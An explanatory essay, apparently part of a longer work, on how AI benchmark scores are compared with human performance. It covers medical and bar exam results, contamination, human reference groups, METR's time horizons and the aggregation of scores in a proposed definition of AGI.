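Even for people, passing the exam is not enough to qualify for the job. American doctors also need a medical degree, and they train for years under supervision before they work alone. The exam checks basic knowledge, as the bar exam does for lawyers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists some skills that medical exams leave out, including taking a patient's history, examining the patient and deciding with incomplete information. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* adds work ethic and time management.

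A machine might acquire some of these abilities, and testers could check for them, but a doctor's job also requires accountability. A licensed doctor answers to a regulator, which can restrict or withdraw the licence. For people, exam results help predict such sanctions. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks in two British postgraduate exams to later sanctions. A language model has no licence to lose, so a hospital, a doctor or the developer has to answer for its mistakes. Its advice may still be good, but "as good as a licensed doctor" can be true of a model's knowledge without the model being fit to take a doctor's place.

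### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to justify the conclusions they draw from tests, because they study things like intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly the way we measure height. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

If an exam measures an ability, its questions should cover the whole ability, and its scores should predict performance outside the test. The scores should also agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies this last check to mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should agree if they all measure mathematical reasoning.

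For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately well, which could shift the percentages, but hardly enough to reverse the overall finding.

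Exams written for people can miss weaknesses in language models. The American mathematics competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, because a person who knows the answer will normally give it both times. But language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and an exam won't reveal this if each question appears only once.

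A system can also reach the right answer in a way no examiner had considered. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that successfully classified skin cancers from photographs, partly by detecting rulers, which were more common in photographs of malignant tumours. A medical student would be unlikely to pass this way, so nobody would have designed the test to prevent it.

### Scores on medical exams

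Language models now pass written medical exams easily. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the USMLE. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026, and all exceeded the human pass mark of 60%. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 67.5%. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. The experts did better on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, scoring 90% compared with 83.8% for the same two models.

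Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices and asked the models to answer in their own words. Across 12 models and 2,576 questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. Answering without choices is arguably closer to what a doctor needs to do, but the human baselines come from the multiple-choice format. Doctors would probably also do worse without the choices, since the options can remind them of a diagnosis or rule out an answer that would otherwise be defensible. The experiment does not show whether removing the choices lowers models' scores more than people's.

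### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the data used to train a model. The model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. Medical benchmarks are public and many websites copy them, so this can happen by accident. *Measuring what Matters* also describes a subtler form, in which developers keep choosing the methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark and gradually fit their models to its questions.

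Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked indirectly by giving each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest for 9.3%. On average, models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points in the multiple-choice format and 14.5 without the choices.

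The effect on the total score is smaller. If a model is 7.4 points more accurate on a quarter of the questions, its overall score is about 0.25 × 7.4, or 1.9 points, higher than its score on the rest. Subtracting 1.9 points would not remove the best models' lead of nearly eight points over the experts on MedQA. The check can be wrong in both directions, because a capable model can infer a question from distinctive answer choices without having seen it, and a model may have seen a question that it cannot reconstruct. Testers get better evidence from new questions that they keep private until the test.

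### From exam questions to hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases. They matched each question with ten hospital records in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the drug or diagnosis that correctly answered the question. A model that knew the relevant medicine should have been able to apply it to both the question and the records. The last column below gives accuracy on records matched to questions the model had answered correctly.

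| Model | MedQA | Hospital records | Records matched to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

GPT-4's figure in the last column is 29%, almost the same as its accuracy on all the records. If an exam answer reliably showed usable knowledge, the figures in that column would be close to 100%.

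The table also gives a rough value of r for machines. Alaa and colleagues call the relationship between the two scores modest, but the correlation between the first two columns of figures is about −0.06. With that value, even a model two standard deviations above the average on MedQA would be no better than average on the hospital records. Seven models are far too few for a precise estimate, and all are now old. Matching cases by the correct answer is also crude, because patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in how hard they are to diagnose. Still, the result shows that models can rank in a different order on a benchmark than on real cases.

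### When members of the public use the models

Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmarks, also led a randomised study at Oxford of a different job, advising people on whether they need medical care. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

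Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models at choosing a response, and significantly better at naming a condition.

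Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73% of conversations. They typically suggested more than one condition, and participants were poor at picking the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

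The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and found that the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how well people using the models did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Simulations in which a language model played the patient did not predict people's results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

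The participants were not ill, and the study used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, and Bean, Payne and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher exam scores will bring better results with real users. They also cite an earlier study of diagnosis problems in which a language model working alone did better than doctors, including doctors who had its help. A machine can therefore do one well-defined part of a job better than a professional even when people gain little from using it.

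### When a test hides an ability

Low scores can mislead as well. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare for longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that it surprises them and that they know more about gravity than their clumsy handling of toys shows.

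Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to make similar allowances. Some image-recognition programs, for example, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they strangely label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, the participants chose the program's label more often than chance would predict, so at least part of the strange behaviour came from the answer format.

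Some failures remain even after such allowances. Researchers once raised a chimpanzee with sign language, in case only its vocal tract had prevented it from talking, but it still did not learn grammar. Nine image-recognition networks were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. Firestone considers this a real difference because neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain it. These networks are much older than today's models, but the method applies equally well to new systems.

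Some of the medical results may also reflect difficulties other than a lack of medical knowledge. GPT-4 often gave no answer when given the hospital records, so its 28% may understate what it knew. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which can itself be a difficulty. In the Oxford study, the models could name the conditions when they had the full scenario, so the failures arose mostly in the conversation.

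Knowledge that never reaches the patient is useless to them, but an employer can change the conditions in which the machine works. A clinic could have a nurse take the history and enter it in full, which might recover much of what the Oxford participants lost. Testers who insist that a machine work exactly as a doctor does may reject a system that would be useful in a different role.

People's failures deserve the same scrutiny as the machine's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Patients also leave out symptoms when they talk to doctors, and doctors miss diagnoses. The Oxford study shows that the models did not improve on a web search, but it had no group that consulted a doctor, so it does not show how far the models fell short of a doctor given the same incomplete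 stories.

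## Which people is the machine compared with?

Any claim that a machine is "better than humans" relies on a reference group, the people its score is compared with, even if the group is unnamed. On GPQA, for example, a score of 50% would beat skilled people from other fields but not specialists in the subject.

### Ordinary people, experts and teams

Tests compare AI with different groups of people. Levels of AGI ranks systems mostly against skilled adults, ARC-AGI uses ordinary people as its baseline, and Google DeepMind has proposed testing a representative sample of adults.

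The average adult is a very low standard for skills that need training, such as programming, but a high one for skills that nearly everybody learns, such as following a conversation in a noisy room, and a professional would hardly be better at these.

"Superhuman" usually means better than the best individual. That person is easier to identify in chess, where the champion has won many games, than from a single exam, where the top scorer out of a thousand candidates is partly lucky and might score lower the next day.

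A team can score higher than any of its members. Suppose three experts each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%, of the time. If they vote, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A machine that scores 75% is better than any of these experts but worse than the three voting together. Real experts often share misconceptions, which makes voting less useful, but a team of specialists can instead give each question to whoever knows most about it.

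### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known percentile in AI comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). It says GPT-4 passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* put GPT-4 ahead of 90% of "the humans that have taken the test".

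The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. It is scored out of 400, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it gave. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's figure fits a chart from the Illinois exam of February 2019, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

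Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates (60%) were repeating it. Martínez therefore estimated where GPT-4 would rank in other groups of candidates.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
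| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. It is 34 points above the median for February candidates (about 264) and 16 points above the median for July candidates (about 282). Comparing GPT-4 with the July group instead of the February group lowers it from the 90th percentile to the 68th.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally have failed before, and they score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. No official percentiles exist for first-timers alone, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average is 287.6, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 was therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average ((298 − 287.6) ÷ 35), which on a bell curve is higher than 62% of first-timers' scores.

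To compare GPT-4 with people who qualified, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of 100 first-timers, 62 score lower than GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 fail. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the value in its table for a score of 300.) Removing the people who fail has a much larger effect on the essay results. About 42 first-timers in 100 write worse essays than GPT-4, but 31 of them are below the pass standard, so GPT-4 beats only about 11 of the remaining 69.

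These figures are estimates. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) puts the failure rate among first-timers at about one in five, well below the 31% Martínez used. If 20 of every 100 first-timers failed and everything else stayed the same, GPT-4 would beat 42 of the 80 who passed, or 53%. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But even if his exact figures are wrong, a group made up largely of people who had already failed was a poor basis for a claim about test takers in general.

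The essay score is the least certain part. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays compared them with successful answers published by Maryland, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They also knew they were marking a machine's work, although independent lawyers who later marked samples blind gave the same or higher scores. Martínez estimates that if the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4's essay score would fall below the 5th percentile among those who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed easily, since its total score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark.

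None of the four groups represents people in general. Candidates have usually been to law school and spent weeks or months preparing for this exam. An adult with no legal training would be close to guessing on the multiple-choice questions and get about 25% right, whereas GPT-4 got about 76%. Compared with all adults, GPT-4 was probably well above the 90th percentile. "Those who passed" also isn't quite the same as "lawyers", because an experienced lawyer who last studied for the exam 20 years ago might do worse than a new graduate.

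Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, as the GPQA Diamond scores showed, so GPT-4's rank on the bar exam doesn't show what AI can do today. But any new percentile can mislead in the same way.

### The conditions of the test

A model's ranking can change even when the reference group stays the same. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer the multiple-choice questions, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Giving the model examples isn't obviously unfair, since human candidates also practise on old papers, but a percentile means little unless the tester describes the instructions.

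Tools are harder to equalise. People take the bar exam without books, but a language model has a great deal of legal text stored in its parameters from training, so Martínez considers the exam effectively open-book for the model. One could let the human candidates use a law library, but they would still have to spend exam time finding the right page.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gets ten independent attempts. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once 97% of the time. A person with the same ability who got one attempt would succeed only 30% of the time. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer, and in practice attempts are not independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated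 attempts by AI systems at the same software tasks. In 83% of cases, a system either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Comparisons can also easily leave out costs, such as that of checking the machine's work, which is a real expense whenever a mistake would matter. In an invented example, a model costs $5 per attempt and completes half its tasks, and a person paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each result. A hundred tasks cost $500 for the model and $5,000 for the checking, and produce 50 successes at $110 each. A professional who took two hours per task at the same rate would cost $200 per task. The machine is cheaper, though by far less than its $5 price suggests, and somebody still has to do the other 50 tasks.

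People also need a reason to try. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, pays professionals to attempt its tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. But Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, admit that these payments encouraged people to guess quickly, or to give up on a hard task and move on to one that would pay better. People's success rate fell to half on tasks of about an hour and a half, even though they were paid for up to eight hours per task. A machine that beat this figure would have beaten people who had a financial reason to give up on hard tasks.

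### What researchers report about the people

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks given to an AI model. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims that AI had outperformed people. They recommend deciding which population the baseline should represent before recruiting anyone, testing enough people, giving people and models comparable tasks and instructions, and reporting the uncertainty in the results. They provide a checklist for doing this.

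*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology, covers some of the same concerns. It says developers should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the machine's. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why one was inappropriate or impractical.

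AI companies did not consistently meet this standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from that spring. All three developers included some of the recommended details about their tests, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. Most of these details would take a few sentences to provide. The main expense is recruiting people to take the tests, especially for hard tasks, because the experts whose scores would be most informative also charge the most.

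### METR's time horizon

METR compares models with people by task length rather than by percentile. It measures how long tasks take people, then estimates each model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run much faster takes eight hours. The people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they usually get the same instructions and tools as the machine.

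If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who needed one hour and four hours, this is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt. METR leaves out failed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks in the current collection and relied on an expert's value instead.

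The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula used by Kwa and colleagues can be written as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1, so p is one half for any β.

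*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 1.37. The predicted success rate is 72% on tasks of 27.5 minutes, 28% on tasks of 110 minutes and 13% on tasks of 220 minutes.

An employer would usually care more about the 80% horizon, and might want 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Kwa and colleagues originally found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons given above differ by a factor of less than three, perhaps partly because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

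A model with a 50% success rate may still complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those and avoid using it for the rest.

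METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, added in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not how long. The human times are also less certain for long tasks, because people typically succeed in fewer than half of their attempts at them. In Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 paper, Mythos is still the last model on the chart.

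### Whose hours?

A task's length in hours still depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from one of METR's software projects to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the project. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes, and a model's horizon would shrink accordingly if METR used maintainers' times.

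The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. The experiment was very small, but METR concludes from it that the model should be compared with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and employers should make the same comparison. A "two-hour horizon" therefore refers to work that would take such a newcomer two hours, not an experienced employee. It also doesn't measure how long the machine takes, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

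The choice of people matters less when measuring the rate of progress. If everyone worked ten times faster, each model's horizon would be a tenth as long, but the horizon would still double at the same rate from model to model. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of rapid improvement than of any particular level of ability.

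Even so, equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's assumption of a steady relationship between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on new tasks. They found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions. In a sample of recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, reading them took 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes, so a longer time didn't necessarily mean a harder problem.

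The tasks also represent only some kinds of work. A program has to be able to score the answers, and the tasks rarely involve other people or punish a single mistake. Models do worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but still hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. The time a task takes people is a useful measure of difficulty only where it predicts how hard the task is for AI.

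### Wording an honest comparison

A comparison can be short and still name the group, the task, the conditions and the success rate. For example, OpenAI could have written that GPT-4 passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with 298 out of 400, that lawyers marked the essays outside the official system, and that the score beat an estimated 62% of first-time candidates. The data would not have supported a claim that GPT-4 did better than most lawyers.

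For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the equivalent would be: "Working alone with METR's tools, the model succeeds in about half its attempts at self-contained software tasks that take 55 minutes for skilled professionals who are new to the project. On tasks that take these professionals 20 minutes, it succeeds in about 80% of attempts."

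## Can tests of human mental ability give a machine a score?

METR's time horizon compares models with people on one kind of work. Psychologists compare people with one another across a much wider range of abilities, using sets of short tests of memory, reasoning, vocabulary and so on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing machines in the same way. Its 33 authors, who include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They score each model out of 100%, and a model counts as AGI only if it gets full marks in every ability.

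GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts this list of abilities with the unspecified "wide range" of tasks in *Levels of AGI*. A list makes the claim easier to check, but the percentages also depend on which abilities are on the list and how the testers add up the results.

### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, summarises over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering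 pairs of unrelated things, below those. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, openly or not, since around 2000.

The battery for machines has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
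| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
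| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after somebody has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is measured by smaller tests worth a few points, usually with a pass mark. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for example, the test-taker has to work out a sorting rule from feedback alone, then notice when the rule changes without warning. A model that makes fewer than 15 errors earns the one point for adaptation. For the grids of shapes, known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, the points depend on how the model ranks among people. It earns nothing below the median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points from there up, in each of two formats, verbal and visual.

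The pass marks make the total a coarse measure of progress. A model earns four points for not making things up only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in a benchmark, without using search. If a new model reduced its rate of false answers from 40% to 6%, users would notice a large improvement, but the score would stay the same. A further reduction from 6% to 4% would add all four points.

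### What the profiles show

Hendrycks and colleagues call the results "jagged", meaning that abilities are far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

The table shows a model's weaknesses better than its strengths, because no ability can earn more than ten points. A model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5 did. The limit is useful because without it, a model could make up for having no memory by being far better than people at algebra.

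GPT-5's scores were also uneven within each ability. Its six points for auditory processing came from transcribing speech and the quality of its own voice, and it earned none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. In visual processing, it earned points for recognising and producing pictures but none for reasoning about them.

The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also combines different kinds of progress. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not handle images or sound, so it scored zero on visual and auditory processing and lost most of the points for working memory. At least 12 of the 30 points came from adding these abilities, 17 came from reading, writing, mathematics and reasoning, and one came from knowledge of culture.

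Both results are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores only for these two models. Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the tests where GPT-5 got zero. For example, the paper relates the card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's results on that benchmark suggest that Astra might earn the point for adaptation. But that is only one point, and guessing the others from unrelated benchmarks would defeat the purpose of a standard battery.

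### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

To test long-term storage, the tester gives a model new information, then starts a new session. The model must recall the information after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, without external tools such as internet search. It might have to remember the hobbies of several fictional people, the plot of a 3,000-word story or how to use an invented cipher. In another test, a user asks the model to put a comma before the "and" in every list, and a week later the tester checks whether it still does so without a reminder.

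Models of this kind do badly because ordinary use does not change their parameters. During a session, a model works from its context window, the text and other material it can take in at once. Anything that matters later has to be put into that window again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this limitation to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Users may not notice the weakness because developers have found ways around it. One is to make the context window long enough for a programmer to load a whole codebase at the start of each session, using working memory in place of long-term memory. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and does not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

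Search is another workaround. A model that can look up a fact is less likely to invent one, but the search hides how unreliable the model's own recall is. Searching a database also does not give it a lasting memory of what it and the user did last month. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

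This is a reasonable warning about forecasts, but it is less clear that a workaround should count against a finished product. People keep diaries, and an employer rarely cares whether an assistant remembers a client's preferences or has written them down. An AI system that saved notes after every session and read them before the next could follow the rule about commas for years.

The notes would fail if something nobody had thought to write down turned out to matter. After a month on a project, a person has also picked up habits and impressions that would be hard to put into words. A machine with a notebook could therefore pass many of the individual memory tests without having everything that long-term memory gives people. Hendrycks and colleagues instead suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

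### Adding up ten abilities

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a point for mathematics counts as much as a point for memory. A system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100% and qualify as AGI, but at lower scores, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another point for point.

Whether GPT-5 ranks above an invented machine called Even, which scores five out of ten for every ability, depends on how the scores are combined. The arithmetic mean puts GPT-5 ahead, 57% to 50%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 has at least one zero, so this puts Even ahead, 50% to 0%. The minimum, which counts only the weakest ability, gives the same result.

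The right way to combine the scores depends on what the total is for. Someone who wants answers to unrelated questions can use GPT-5's strengths and ignore its lack of memory. But if a machine has to manage a building project for a year, forgetting everything between sessions could ruin the work, however good the machine is at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to favour this stricter view when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, yet they calculate their total by adding the scores together. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and zero for memory storage, and they recommend always publishing the ten separate scores.

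Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. Suppose memory storage counts for a share *w* of the total and the other nine abilities divide the rest equally. GPT-5 averages 63.3% on those nine and scores 0% on storage, so its total is 63.3% × (1 − *w*). Even's total is always 50%. GPT-5 is ahead when storage counts for 10%, as in the published score, but behind when storage counts for more than about 21%.

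One profile ranks ahead of another under every set of positive weights only if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven abilities and equalled it in the other three, so it ranks ahead whatever positive weights people choose. Compared with Even, GPT-5 is better in five abilities and worse in five, so people have to decide which abilities matter more.

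Giving every ability 10% is still a decision about how much each one counts. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and because they don't know how important each ability is in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The way the list divides abilities also affects their weight. Three of the ten headings concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If a tester merged memory storage and retrieval into one ability and averaged their scores, the same GPT-5 would have 55 points out of 90, or 61%.

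### How strictly should a score punish weakness?

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, called generalised means. For scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, the formula is:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

The number p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when p is 0, so the geometric mean is used there. The table shows the results for a pair of scores, 80% and 20%, and for the two profiles.

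| p | Name | Scores of 80% and 20% | GPT-5 | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.5 | No common name | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 32% | 0% | 50% |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 20% | 0% | 50% |

Even's score never changes, because none of its abilities is weaker than the others. GPT-5's score falls below Even's at about p = 0.5, well before the formula becomes as strict as the geometric mean.

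Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averaging the height of the curve over the whole range from p = 1 to p = −1. A machine then needs balanced abilities to score well, but one bad result doesn't automatically reduce its score to zero. On this measure GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%. Fourati started from a slightly higher total of 58% for GPT-5, but the one-point difference has little effect on the result.

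The way zeros are handled makes a much larger difference. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks so that it doesn't reduce the strict averages to zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16% instead of 0%. With a thousandth it would be about 31%, and with a billionth about 8%. No memory test could distinguish these three values, since all of them mean that the model remembered practically nothing, so the choice between them changes the result without reflecting any fact about the model.

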